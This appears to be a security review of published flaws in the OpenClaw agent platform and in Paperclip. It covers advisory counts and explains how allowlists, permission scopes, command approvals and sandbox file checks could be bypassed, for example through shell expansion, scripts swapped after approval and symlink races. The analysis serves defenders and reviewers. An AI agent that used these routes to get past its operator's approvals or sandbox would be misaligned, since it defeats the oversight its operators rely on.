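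| Date in 2026 | Source | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Suwansathit and colleagues | 223 | Advisories, first two waves |
| 10 March | Gooding | 255 | Advisories |
| Before 18 March | CertiK | over 280 | Advisories |
| Before 18 March | CertiK | over 100 | CVE numbers |
| 15 April | Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 | Advisories |
| 6 May | flyingpenguin | 413 | CVE records that name OpenClaw |
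| 15 May | Zhang and colleagues | 602 | Advisories |
| Late September | stack.watch | 608 | CVE numbers for OpenClaw itself; 638 with related products |

The advisory totals agree well with one another when CVE totals are counted separately. A maintainer can publish an advisory on GitHub without approval, but a CVE number must come from an authorised organisation, and many projects never request one. In early March, the security company VulnCheck asked to handle 170 OpenClaw advisories that had no CVE number. MITRE, which oversees part of the CVE system, objected that the procedure was meant for individual flaws, not for a whole supplier. One OpenClaw maintainer replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks", referring to GitHub's advisories.

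VulnCheck evidently found another way, since by 6 May it had assigned 376 of the 413 CVE records. The CVE total had roughly quadrupled since mid-March, while the number of advisories had only about doubled, so much of the apparent surge came from assigning CVE numbers to flaws that were already public. The delay can be long. On 26 September, stack.watch listed new CVE numbers for several flaws already fixed in version 2026.7.1, whose number suggests a July release.

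Gooding explains that most companies' scanning tools look for CVE numbers. In early March, a tool that relied on them alone would have missed those 170 advisories. VPN Central's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking* notes that GitHub's automatic alerts also leave out advisories its staff haven't reviewed. Gooding cites a 2026 study of more than 288,000 advisories in GitHub's database, which found that GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of them.

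Duplicate entries raise some totals. Corgea, a code-security company, lists OpenClaw entries with "Duplicate Advisory" in their titles, and one description appears twice in GitLab's list. According to VPN Central, advisories from GitHub projects enter GitHub's database quickly, while records that start in the National Vulnerability Database enter slowly. The same flaw could plausibly enter both ways. Other publishers combine several flaws into a single notice, which lowers totals. Cybersecurity Help's bulletin covers 31 flaws, and a notice from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, covers several GitHub advisories.

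Counting flaws by type is also difficult, because some records have several labels, the wrong label or none. GCVE's record for CVE-2026-53853 has two labels, one for incorrect authorisation and one for a failed protection mechanism, so the flaw counts under both types. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues found a flaw labelled as missing authorisation that was really code injection, and other records with no label. They replaced 58 different labels with 14 broader types and sorted every flaw again by hand.

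### Whether more advisories mean a less safe platform

The number of published flaws in a platform depends partly on how hard people searched and how much of what it learned the project published, so a platform with 602 is not necessarily less safe than one with ten. OpenClaw's advisories arrived at about 4 a day during the first wave, more than 12 a day in the last twelve days of February, and about 5 a day after that. The platform is very unlikely to have become three times as dangerous for those twelve days, so the increase probably reflects more searching. Suwansathit and colleagues connect the third wave with a more mature disclosure process and a wider group of researchers.

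The agent framework PraisonAI is a more extreme case. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa analysed 1,352 advisories from the first half of 2026 for packages on PyPI, the main index of Python software. PraisonAI had 120 of them, more than any other project, and 38 came out on a single day. LangChain and its related packages had 6. Costa attributes the PraisonAI cluster to a systematic audit, so the difference surely doesn't mean that PraisonAI is twenty times as dangerous as LangChain. All 120 advisories list a version that fixes the flaw.

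Developers sometimes fix flaws without publishing them, which can also make a project's list of known flaws short or even empty. Shen and colleagues therefore searched public bug reports as well as vulnerability databases when they studied 50 popular agent applications.

The severity ratings give some idea of which flaws each group publishes. OpenClaw is missing from Costa's data because it is a JavaScript program, but its figures can be compared with Costa's.

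| Group | Flaws | High or critical | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, January to May 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | 446 | 33% | Incorrect authorisation, 17% |
| 50 agent applications (Shen and colleagues) | 221 | 74% | Code injection, 22% |
| AI tools on PyPI, first half of 2026 (Costa) | 347 | 71% | Path traversal and missing authorisation, 12% each |
| Web applications and frameworks on PyPI, same period (Costa) | 160 | 40% | Cross-site scripting, 15% |

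OpenClaw has the most flaws in the table and the smallest share of serious ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that it discloses minor flaws that most other projects fix quietly. But the severity ratings come from OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers, and its trust model, which treats every authenticated caller as trusted, may also keep them low.

Ordinary web frameworks do better in Costa's figures. Django, the highest-ranked of them, had 16 advisories in six months. The typical web flaw was cross-site scripting, a failure to clean up what a page displays, whereas about a third of the flaws in AI tools concerned who is allowed to do what. Even without PraisonAI, advisories for AI tools rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, spread across 20 projects. Costa works for Safety, which sells a vulnerability database, so she has an interest in concluding that AI tools need watching.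 But she checked the records behind the seven AI packages with the most advisories, and 96% of those advisories named a fixed version, so the flaws seem to be real. Age probably explains much of the difference, since people have been reporting bugs in Django for two decades and the easy ones were fixed long ago.

More scrutiny can't fully explain OpenClaw's record either, because operators were already running the faulty code before researchers reported it. If researchers had only been working through a backlog of old mistakes while the project learned from each one, the common types should have become rarer. OpenClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues split at 1 April, allows a rough test. Path traversal fell from 24 advisories before that date to 7 after it, and command injection fell from 20 to 10. Incorrect authorisation fell only from 40 to 37, even though the later period was about two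 weeks shorter. These numbers are approximate because the benchmark is missing some recent advisories. Still, a type of mistake that keeps appearing after two months of intense review is a better reason for concern than the total of 602.

The relevant number for a particular installation is how many of the flaws are still in the version it runs. The security engineer Jerry Gamblin maintains the tracker behind flyingpenguin's figure. After other researchers pointed out that readers could mistake the number of advisories for the number of unpatched flaws, he added the versions in which flaws were fixed.

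### Why resource flaws may be under-reported

Resource flaws are a small part of every count. They make up 7 of the 190 advisories in the February set, 17 of the 446 in OpenClawBench and 18 of Akhond and colleagues' 521 labels, or between 3% and 4% of each. Of the 221 flaws Shen and colleagues found, 16 (7%) were denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker make a program unavailable.

Some of the missing flaws are filed under other labels. OpenClawBench has another 6 under CWE-770, which covers allocating resources without a limit, and GCVE has one under CWE-799, which covers failing to limit how often something may happen. A search for CWE-400, the label behind the figure of 17, would miss them all. Zhang and colleagues also chose to leave out exhaustion that shows up only at run time, but this probably matters less than it seems. The two exclusions they list, of 130 and 26 advisories,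 account for every advisory they dropped, so the benchmark doesn't appear to have lost any for this reason.

More flaws probably never get an advisory. OpenClaw's maintainers want a report to show that something crossed a boundary, and an agent that wastes its own operator's money doesn't cross one. One Reddit user described an agent that got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Most people would report that as an ordinary bug, if they reported it at all, and Akhond and colleagues collected only GitHub issues with a security label. Their Reddit filter may have had the same bias, since the concerns they name among its 20 example posts are data leaks, unauthorised access, unsafe code and compliance, not runaway costs.

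Researchers who want impressive findings may not look for these flaws either. In Shen and colleagues' data, denial-of-service flaws have an average severity of 6.5, compared with 7.9 for all flaws.

Resource flaws may also really be less common, or the project may have fixed most of the obvious ones early. OpenClawBench has 14 advisories for resource exhaustion from before April and only 3 from after it, and GitLab's list includes several early ones about missing size limits on incoming messages, downloads and archives. But those limits apply to data that arrives from outside. The Reddit user's agent ran up its bill through its own retries, which a cap on attachment size would not have stopped.

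## Checking who may give the agent orders

Permission mistakes are the most common type of flaw in OpenClaw's public record, so a reviewer has good reason to start with the code that decides whose orders the agent accepts. The reviewer mainly compares the check that the platform's rules require with the check that the code makes. In most of the published cases, the code had a check that worked as its developer intended but tested something slightly different from what the rules required.

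### One allowlist entry, two ways to match it

Nextcloud Talk is the chat service of Nextcloud, software that organisations run on their own servers to store and share files. Each message it sends to OpenClaw includes the sender's account ID, which stays the same for the life of the account, and their display name, which they can change at any time.

Suppose an operator puts "alice" on the allowlist, meaning the colleague whose account ID is alice. The adapter should admit a message only if the sender's account ID is on the list. But the function that made this decision, which Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce, also looked for the sender's display name on the list if the ID wasn't there. Any Nextcloud user could pass this check by using the display name "alice", which takes no special rights.

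| Sender's account ID | Sender's display name | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice | Alice Martin | Admitted, by ID | Admitted, by ID |
| bob | Bob | Refused | Refused |
| bob | alice | Admitted, by display name | Refused |

The fix only deleted code. The developers removed the display name from the function's inputs and from the three calls to the function, so it can no longer use the name to find a match. They also removed "name" from the list of match reasons the function can return. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, so the compiler now reports an error before the program runs if any other code still relies on a match by name.

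OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3, and gives 2026.2.6 as the first fixed version. The adapter is an optional plug-in that operators install separately. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for the same flaw, *CVE-2026-28474* (2026), labels it incorrect authorisation, whereas OSV uses CWE-290, bypassing authentication by spoofing. Either label is defensible, because the message contained the sender's true ID and the adapter also accepted a field that anyone could fake.

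### A test that recorded the flaw as a feature

OpenClaw's Telegram adapter matched allowlist entries against either the sender's numeric ID or their username. Only one account can hold a Telegram username at a time, but anyone who later takes over an allowlisted username inherits its access, perhaps without knowing that OpenClaw is involved.

One of OpenClaw's own tests checked that the agent accepted a group message from a sender whom the operator had listed by username, and the test passed. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test but renamed it to say the adapter blocks such messages, and changed the number of times the message handler should run from one to zero. The Nextcloud adapter also had a passing test for matches by display name. A passing test shows only that the code does what its developer wanted, so a reviewer learns more from reading what behaviour the tests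 check for than from seeing that they pass.

Removing usernames would have locked out everyone an operator had listed by username. The developers therefore added a repair to OpenClaw's diagnostic tool that looks up each listed username on Telegram and replaces it with the account's numeric ID. The lookup presumably finds only the account that holds the username now. If a username changed hands before the operator ran the tool, the stranger's ID would become the permanent entry, so the operator should confirm the new IDs with the people concerned.

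### Why separate adapters repeated the mistake

The thirteen advisories with this cause in the February set cover at least seven services, including Nextcloud Talk, Telegram, Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, developers wrote each adapter independently, following its service's conventions, and OpenClaw had no shared component for establishing a sender's identity. Each developer had to decide which field to trust, and they kept choosing the readable one. This is understandable because operators know their colleagues' names and rarely know their account numbers, but the documentation of every affected service distinguishes the permanent field from the changeable one.

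Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all thirteen. This is probably a little optimistic, since each adapter would still have to pass it the right field. But a reviewer could then check one line per adapter instead of fifteen different matching routines.

Later advisories support their argument that the problem lies in the design. Matrix was among the thirteen, and Corgea lists a later flaw, CVE-2026-53811, in which a Matrix allowlist could again match a display name. The Nextcloud adapter had a similar flaw in its list of permitted rooms. According to GitLab's *GHSA-5f7h-p83x-5vc2* (2026), a duplicate of the original advisory for CVE-2026-35624, the adapter matched rooms by name instead of by their permanent tokens, so two rooms with the same name could both match one entry. The first Nextcloud fix had covered people's names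 but not room names.

A permanent ID can also identify the wrong kind of thing. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw checked WhatsApp messages against an allowlist of senders with elevated rights. The rule required the ID of a trusted person, but the code accepted the ID of the group in which the message arrived. Anyone who could post in such a group could presumably use rights meant for an individual. The flaw first appeared in version 2026.3.22, after the Nextcloud flaw had been fixed, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.6.6. Replacing every name with a numeric ID would not have prevented this flaw, so reviewers also need to check what each ID refers to.

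### Permissions that the caller declares for itself

During the handshake, a program that connects directly to the gateway requests specific scopes. This is reasonable, since a program that only displays status doesn't need admin rights and can request less than the operator would allow. But the gateway must check the request against its own record of what that caller may have.

Pairing normally ties scopes to a particular device. CVE-2026-22172 arose because some background programs connected with only the shared token or password and no device identity, so the gateway had no record of which scopes they were allowed. A shared token doesn't identify the caller who uses it. Even so, once the gateway had validated the token, it let the program keep whatever scopes it had declared, including admin. According to Averlon's *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8*, version 2026.3.12 fixed the flaw by making the gateway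 clear any scope on these connections that it can't tie to something on its own side. The developers also added tests for connections without a device. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) confirm the CVE number and the fixed version and rate the flaw critical.

This is a flaw even though OpenClaw's trust model treats authenticated callers as trusted, because the level of trust depends on the kind of connection. OpenClaw deliberately gives the operator's browser control page full trust once it presents the shared secret, but it does not extend this to every background program that knows the secret. The flaw matters little to an operator who runs the gateway alone and has never given the token to another program. But if an operator gave the token to, say, a monitoring script and expected it to stay within the read scope, that limit was not enforced.

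OpenClaw had already fixed a version of this mistake in February. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*, the gateway let callers with the shared token assign themselves higher scopes if they presented a self-signed, unpaired device identity. The fix, in version 2026.2.25, required pairing but exempted some control-page connections, including those through a trusted proxy, where a reverse proxy logs people in and the gateway relies on the result. The March fix for CVE-2026-22172 also left out the control page.

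The exempted connections then turned out to have the same flaw. OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026) records that control-page sessions without a device identity could keep scopes they had declared for themselves if they were behind a trusted proxy. OpenClaw fixed that in version 2026.3.22. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026), the gateway still accepted declared scopes from such sessions before it had approved a pairing or established what the proxy's users were allowed. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.18. Exceptions listed in a fix are an obvious place to look for the next flaw, though the developers may have had good reasons for each one, such as not locking operators out of their own control page.

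### The caller who says it is the owner

Cyera's *Claw Chain* disclosure of May 2026 included a simpler flaw in OpenClaw, which runs a local MCP service that lets programs on the same machine use its tools over loopback. Some of those tools are for the owner only. To decide whether a request came from the owner, the service checked a header that the caller could set itself.

Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry for CVE-2026-44118 describes the fix, released in version 2026.4.22. The service now issues one token to the owner and a different one to everyone else, and it identifies the owner solely by the token that authenticated the request. It ignores the old header, which any caller could set, and OpenClaw no longer sends it.

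The summary in NVD's *CVE-2026-44118* misidentifies the cause. It states that vulnerable versions derived owner status from "spoofable server-issued bearer tokens", but the header was what callers could fake, and the server-issued tokens are the fix. A developer who relied on that summary might remove the tokens and leave the flaw in place. A reviewer should therefore read the project's own advisory, and preferably the code change, before deciding what flaw a CVE number refers to.

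NixOS lists another flaw that let less trusted callers run owner-only tools through the same service. It first appeared in version 2026.5.20, less than a month after the owner fix if the version numbers are dates, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.6.6.

### Pairing that grants more than the approver holds

Pairing creates new callers, so a mistake there can undo a correct check at the handshake. OpenClaw adopted the rule that nobody may grant a permission they don't hold. For example, an operator might let a phone approve new devices without giving it control over the gateway's settings. That phone must not be able to approve a device with that control.

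The code behind CVE-2026-32922 broke this rule when a caller rotated a token, that is, replaced a paired device's access token with a new one. It checked that the device was approved for every scope requested for the new token, but not that the caller held those scopes. If the operator's laptop was approved for admin, a phone without the admin scope could request an admin token for the laptop and receive it.

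Corgea rates this flaw 9.9, and NVD's *CVE-2026-32922* (2026) classifies it as incorrect privilege assignment. PT Security's database entry *PT-2026-27151* confirms that the original check looked only at the target device and that version 2026.3.11 added the comparison with the caller. On installations with paired nodes, an admin token could also let its holder run commands on those machines.

About two weeks later, OpenClaw fixed a related flaw in the chat command for approving a new device. By then the central approval function compared the request with the approver's scopes, but the command didn't pass it those scopes. As a result, someone who could pair devices but had no admin rights could approve a device that asked for admin, according to GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), which lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33579. The fix, in version 2026.3.28, was to pass the scopes. A permission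 check should refuse a request when one of its inputs is missing, but this one evidently allowed it.

The advisory's title describes the flaw as having "reopened" the earlier escalation. The comparison has to hold at every step in the life of a pairing, and OpenClaw has published flaws at most of them:

- To enrol, a device needs a setup code. Before version 2026.5.4, according to NixOS, people whom the operator had allowed to chat with the agent could issue such codes even if they weren't the owner. The resulting credentials lasted until somebody removed them by hand.
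- While a request waits for approval, its contents should stay fixed. Corgea describes CVE-2026-53862, through which someone with the pending code could use it again and ask for wider scopes.
- Nodes have their own approval route. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) reports that this route did not consistently require the approver to hold every scope the node asked for.
- Token rotation needed a second fix in April. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026), it could issue tokens for roles that had never gone through approval for that device. The March fix had limited tokens by the caller's scopes, which did not settle this question.
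- A device can pair again. Under CVE-2026-53852, which Corgea rates as medium, a request that listed no scopes could skip the comparison altogether. An empty set is a subset of every set, so a reviewer has to look at what the platform grants when a request names nothing.
- Revoking a token should end the authority that came with it. Corgea describes CVE-2026-53843, in which a session that the device still had open could restore a node's authority after somebody had revoked its token.

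Most of these flaws require the attacker to have some access already, and they make little difference to an operator whose only paired device is their own laptop. They matter to anyone who has given a device, a program or a colleague limited rights and relies on those limits. Testing approval alone would have found only some of them. A reviewer needs to check issuing, requesting, approving, rotating, re-pairing and revoking separately, and to repeat the approval tests on each route that leads to approval.

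### Commands that skip the scope check

A gateway can record a caller's scopes correctly and still fail to check them, as happened with the command for editing the allowlist, which did not require the admin scope. Requiring the write scope to send a chat message is sensible, but the platform runs some messages directly as commands, without involving the model. A command may require a higher scope than sending a message does, so it needs a separate check.

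GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) reports that the allowlist command checked only whether the sender was authorised to use commands at all. At least four comparable commands, including those for changing the configuration and managing plug-ins, already required admin scope. This comparison also made the report acceptable to the maintainers, because the fix would apply an existing boundary rather than create a new one. The report recommends adding a single call to the existing scope check, along with tests that a caller with write scope is refused and one with admin scope is not.

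The check had been missing since version 2026.1.20, about two months before the fix. In that time OpenClaw published separate advisories for at least two other chat commands with missing checks, one of which the report describes as the same class of authorisation flaw. The report recommends searching all the remaining commands that change something for missing checks. Doing so after the first advisory would probably have uncovered this flaw too.

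Two other functions didn't check the sender. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), before version 2026.3.1 people who were not on the allowlist could stop the agent with ordinary phrases and get the output of the command that lists models. Neither gives a stranger control of the machine, and the severity is 5.3, but being able to stop the agent lets a stranger interrupt any job halfway through. The allowlist is supposed to determine whether the platform responds to a sender at all, and it can't do that if some functions run without it. Perhaps these two seemed too harmless to need protection.

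New code kept repeating the omission. NixOS lists two flaws that first appeared in OpenClaw 2026.6.6, one in the actions an agent can take on a Discord server and one in the code for changing messages. Both skipped the check on who had made the request, and OpenClaw fixed both by 2026.6.9. A third flaw, in version 2026.6.5, let some ways of installing a plug-in skip the installation policy. It is encouraging that somebody caught these flaws within a few releases, but they also suggest that the project was still relying on each developer to remember the check.

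### Local connections taken as proof of identity

Many platforms treat a request from the same machine as a request from the operator. This used to be a reasonable assumption for a program on a personal computer. It is less reliable on a machine that also has containers, other users' accounts or a browser, because all of these can make local connections for someone other than the operator.

When OpenClaw is set up with a trusted proxy, the proxy logs a person in and forwards the request with that person's identity in a header. The gateway should accept this header only from the proxy, but before version 2026.5.18 it in effect accepted it from any local address. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026), another program on the same machine that could reach the gateway's port could supply the header itself and take on the operator's identity.

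An attacker must already have access to the machine to use this flaw, and a program running under the operator's account can usually do a lot of damage without it. The flaw is more serious on a server where the operator has confined other programs, because it gives them a way around the confinement.

### The same mistakes in Paperclip

These mistakes also occur outside OpenClaw, in Paperclip, an open-source program for running many agents. Paperclip groups agents into "companies" with their own tasks and settings. One installation can host several companies and is supposed to keep them separate. OpenClaw offers no such guarantee for people who share a gateway.

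*Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), published in August on behalf of the security company Oasis Security, describes three flaws in Paperclip. The most serious, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. In the mode where users sign in, Paperclip correctly allowed only an administrator of the installation to create a company directly, but it let users with a lower level of access import one from a file. Importing also creates a company, and the file can define agents and the commands they run on the server. Layani explains in the technical report that the developers had treated the import as moving data, when it amounted to installing a program.

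The lower level of access was also easy to get. By default, anyone could register on Paperclip without confirming an email address, and a new user could approve their own request for a long-lasting credential. The approval step checked only that a signed-in user had agreed, when it should have required a decision by someone other than the applicant. OpenClaw's pairing flaws, by contrast, let people approve more access than they had themselves.

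Paperclip's fix applies the same check when a user previews an import and when they carry it out. Only an administrator of the installation may now import a new company, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. The fix left registration open, so operators who don't want strangers to have accounts still have to change that setting.

The flaw was public months before the August report, since GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) dates from 10 April. That entry lists 2026.410.0 as the fixed version, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679* and Layani both list 2026.416.0, which is the safer version to require. GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026) describes a mistake of the same kind that 2026.410.0 left unfixed in the code that creates access tokens for agents. The code checked that the caller had an account with the general level of access, but not that the caller belonged to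 the company that owned the agent, so a newly registered user could get a token for any agent in any company.

The second flaw in Layani's report concerns routes, the addresses at which a web program accepts requests. When a request arrived without credentials, Paperclip's central code labelled it as coming from nobody and passed it on, leaving each route to refuse it. Several routes didn't, including one that returned data from an agent's run and another that returned instructions written for agents. GitLab's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j* (2026) adds that some of the open routes could also change data.

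The person who reported the flaw suggested that the central code refuse every request without credentials by default, except for a short public list of routes such as signing in, according to the advice reproduced in PT Security's *PT-2026-35330*. A forgotten check would then block people who should have access, and they would soon complain, whereas under the existing design it admits everyone and may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The changes that Layani describes repair the affected routes and add tests, but they rely on future developers remembering to add checks more than the suggested default would.

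In local mode, Paperclip treated every request that arrived over loopback as an administrator's and asked for no credentials. A web page in the developer's browser could exploit this by reaching the local service under a misleading hostname. Version 0.3.1 blocks this route by checking the hostname, and NVD's *CVE-2026-77087* confirms both the flaw and the version. The check doesn't establish who is calling, so Paperclip may still treat requests from other programs on the machine as an administrator's.

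Oasis Security sells tools for controlling what agents can access, so it has an interest in presenting these flaws as part of a wider pattern. Two platforms are also too few to show how common the flaws are. But the flaws have public advisories and fixes, and separate teams introduced them in separate code, so a reviewer of a third platform has good reason to look for them.

### Questions to ask of each entry point

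An entry point is any place where the platform accepts a request: a channel adapter, a gateway method, a chat command, a web route, a pairing step or an import. After listing them all, a reviewer can ask these questions about each one.

1. Which field identifies the caller, and who can change it? If the service's documentation says that users can edit or transfer the field, it can't serve as an allowlist entry. It should also refer to one person or device, unless the operator meant to admit a whole group.
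2. Where did the caller's permissions come from? It should be possible to trace every scope and every owner flag to a record that the platform made itself. A value that the caller sent may reduce its permissions but never add to them.
3. If the request creates or extends someone's access, does the code compare the new access with what the approver holds? The reviewer should try a request with no scopes listed and one that arrives without the approver's details, and should confirm that applicants can't approve themselves.
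4. What else leads to the same result? If a setting can change through a command, a web route and an imported file, all of them should call the same check. Where one is more lenient, the developers should be able to give a reason.
5. What happens if a developer forgets the check? On a well-designed platform the request fails. If it succeeds, the reviewer has to inspect every route individually and do so again after each release.
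6. What does the code infer from a local address or a proxy's header? Neither identifies a person, so the platform should also ask for a credential that other programs on the machine don't have.
7. Do the tests include callers who should fail? For each permission there should be a test with a caller just below the required level, and the reviewer should look closely at any test whose name describes letting someone in.

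## Checking that a permission covers what is actually done

A platform can identify a caller correctly, confirm that they may give orders, and still do something that nobody authorised. Suppose the agent tidying the operator's downloads folder asks to run a script that renames invoices, and the operator allows it once. The operator has agreed only that this agent, in this conversation, may run this program one time, with these arguments and the script as it stands now. The platform therefore has to tie the approval to the actor, the exact action, the resource and the period. If it records any of these imprecisely, that part can change after the operator has answered, and the approval will still look valid.

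These flaws mostly affect careful operators, who have switched to an allowlist or prompts and rely on them to limit what runs. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the operator's own machine without a prompt, so there is no approval to bypass. OpenClaw describes approvals as a way to reduce accidents, not as a boundary between users. Even so, its maintainers have published many advisories about approvals that didn't match what the platform ran.

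### Command text and what the system executes

The command policy had 77 flaws, a concentration that Suwansathit and colleagues blame on the assumption that a command's text is enough to show what it will do. Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw fixed the three flaws they examined most closely.

The assumption is false because a shell interprets the text before anything runs. It fills in variables, replaces wildcards with file names, joins some lines and decides where one argument ends and the next begins. The program that starts may exist mainly to start another. Many programs also accept more than one spelling of the same option. An allowlist that compares text with saved entries has to account for all of this. Wherever it doesn't, a command the operator never permitted can pass the check and run.

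Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the allowlist first determine how the shell will interpret a command, and refuse any command it can't resolve. They argue that a longer list of forbidden commands won't solve the problem. The February fixes partly implemented their recommendation. One fix expands shortened options to their full names before comparing them with the forbidden ones, and refuses any option that is unknown or ambiguous. Another needed a new module, because the original code recognised only a fixed set of programs that launch others.

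Code of this kind has to be kept up to date with every shell and every program on the allowlist. The same study suggests a simpler alternative, running allowlisted commands without a shell and passing the program and its arguments directly to the operating system. The program then receives the same arguments that the platform checked.

OpenClaw has done something similar for a short list of text-processing programs that can run without an allowlist entry, provided they don't open files. GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) records that the platform checked these programs' arguments before the shell had expanded them, so a program could read a file without any prompt. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, the platform now makes the shell treat those arguments as literal text, so the platform doesn't need to predict how the shell will change them after the check.

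The same gap remained in CVE-2026-44115, part of Cyera's *Claw Chain* disclosure. A command passed the check, and the shell then filled in environment variables, the named values that a program inherits when it starts, which often include passwords and API keys. Cyera describes the harm as exposure of those secrets, while The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) describes it as running unapproved commands, which would be worse. Both give the flaw a severity of 8.8. OpenClaw fixed it about two months after publishing the earlier flaw in its text-processing list.

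Reading commands more strictly also interrupts ordinary work. In allowlist mode, OpenClaw refuses to redirect a command's output to a file or to run one command nested inside another. It accepts a chain of commands only if every command in it is on the list. The Mac companion app is stricter and treats almost any text containing shell symbols as unlisted. Many harmless commands use those symbols, so an agent that combines several steps into one command will often trigger an approval prompt or a refusal.

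### What the approver sees

A human approver also judges a command by its text, so the approval prompt has to show exactly what will run. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes how OpenClaw tidied the spacing in the command it showed for approval but ran the original. A spacing difference that the approver was unlikely to see could therefore cause a different program to run.

An attempt to harden the approvals then introduced a new flaw. OpenClaw 2026.3.1 rewrote the command, and the rewritten form could mean something different from what the person had approved, according to GitLab's *GHSA-g87j-gm7p-6vw2* (2026), a duplicate of the original advisory. A script the approver did not know about could therefore run from the working directory.

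Environment variables are part of the action too, because they can change what a program does. Corgea lists CVE-2026-32058, a flaw that let someone who knew the identifier of an approved request reuse it with different variables. Its severity is only 2.6, but the operator had approved neither the new variables nor a second run.

According to its June documentation, OpenClaw uses a single record to approve and run commands on paired nodes. Before asking for approval, the platform draws up a plan containing the command, working directory and session, which is stored with the approval. Once the operator agrees, the gateway forwards the stored plan and ignores later edits by the caller. If the caller has changed the command, directory, agent or session, the gateway refuses the run.

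This design is much better than comparing two pieces of text that different parts of the program produced. It also lets a reviewer look specifically for code that rebuilds the command after approval. There should be no such code, or the program should at least compare the rebuilt command with the stored version immediately afterwards.

### Approving a script without its contents

A command can stay the same while the file it names changes. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenClaw checked whether a script had been approved but not whether its content had changed since. In the invoice example, anyone able to edit the script while the request was pending, or just after the operator approved it, could have made OpenClaw run different code under the operator's approval. The institute calls this flaw high-severity in its text,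 but its table lists the only authorisation bypass in OpenClaw as medium.

A recorded OpenClaw flaw fits this description. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes an approval that fixed the command's arguments, including the script's name, but not the script's content. VulnCheck's *Script Content Modification via Mutable Operand Binding in system.run* credits the discovery to the researcher tdjackey. The institute anonymised its cases, so it may have independently found the same flaw or a similar one.

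OpenClaw needed three attempts to fix the problem. On 7 March, the developers changed it to save a snapshot of the script at approval and compare the script with that snapshot just before running it, but only for shell scripts and a few interpreters (programs that run scripts in a particular language). The next day, the maintainers reviewed the fix and found two script-running programs it had missed, which they added on 9 March.

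The advisory calls this second version complete. But OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), published four days later, describes more script runners that OpenClaw didn't cover. The code tracked scripts only for a fixed list of runners. For any other runner, it took no snapshot and so skipped the comparison.

The third fix changed how OpenClaw handles unknown cases. It now refuses to run such a command under an approval unless it can identify exactly one file to snapshot. When a new script runner appears, operators will get a refusal and probably report it, whereas the old code let the script run and gave them no reason to report anything.

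That refusal affects a lot of normal programming work. It covers the named tasks that many software projects define, such as "build" or "test", code written directly into a command, and scripts for which OpenClaw can't identify a single file. In these cases, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox, a separate machine, or an explicit decision to trust the command or to run without prompts. An operator in a hurry may well choose to run without prompts, which also removes every other check.

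A snapshot of one file also can't show whether other files have changed. Many scripts load helper files when they run, and somebody could alter a helper without changing the main script. OpenClaw acknowledges that its binding doesn't model every way a runtime loads code. An approval bound to a script therefore doesn't necessarily cover everything the script will execute.

### Checking a path and then opening it

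Minutes can pass between checking an approval and using it, while the gap for files may be a tiny fraction of a second. A program that tries repeatedly can still exploit that shorter gap. Cyera's disclosure includes two such file flaws, CVE-2026-44113 for reading and CVE-2026-44112 for writing, both in OpenShell, one of the systems OpenClaw can use as a sandbox. The code checked that a path was inside the permitted folder and then opened that path in a separate step. Between the two steps, someone could replace the file at that path with a symbolic link, which redirects to a file somewhere else.

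The writing flaw is more dangerous because it allows lasting changes to the machine outside the sandbox. Cyera rates it 9.6 and the reading flaw 7.7, although The Hacker News lists a second score of 6.3 for each. An attacker must already control something that runs inside the sandbox, but this hardly makes the flaws less urgent for OpenShell users, since people use a sandbox because they expect to run code they don't trust.

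The same mistake had already come up in OpenClaw's code for reading files in a remote sandbox, where one function checked the path and another read the file, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026). It can also affect commands. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) concerns an approved command whose working directory was a link, which somebody could point at a different directory before the command ran. Suwansathit and colleagues also found eight advisories in the February set in which the platform checked that a path was inside a folder before following the links in it.

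The usual remedy is to open the file first, check what was opened, and then read or write through that same open file. Checking the path a second time is easier, but it only shortens the gap between the check and the use. In code review, the suspicious pattern is a function that approves a path and returns it as text for another function to open.

| What could change after the check | First fixed version | Source |
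|---|---|---|
| The directory in which an approved command ran | 2026.2.25 | GitLab |
| The environment variables of an approved command | 2026.2.26 | Corgea |
| The content of an approved script, for the common runners | 2026.3.8 | GitLab |
| The content of an approved script, for other runners | 2026.3.11 | OSV |
| A file that the agent read through a remote sandbox | 2026.3.31 | GCVE |
| A file that the agent read or wrote in OpenShell | 2026.4.22 | The Hacker News |

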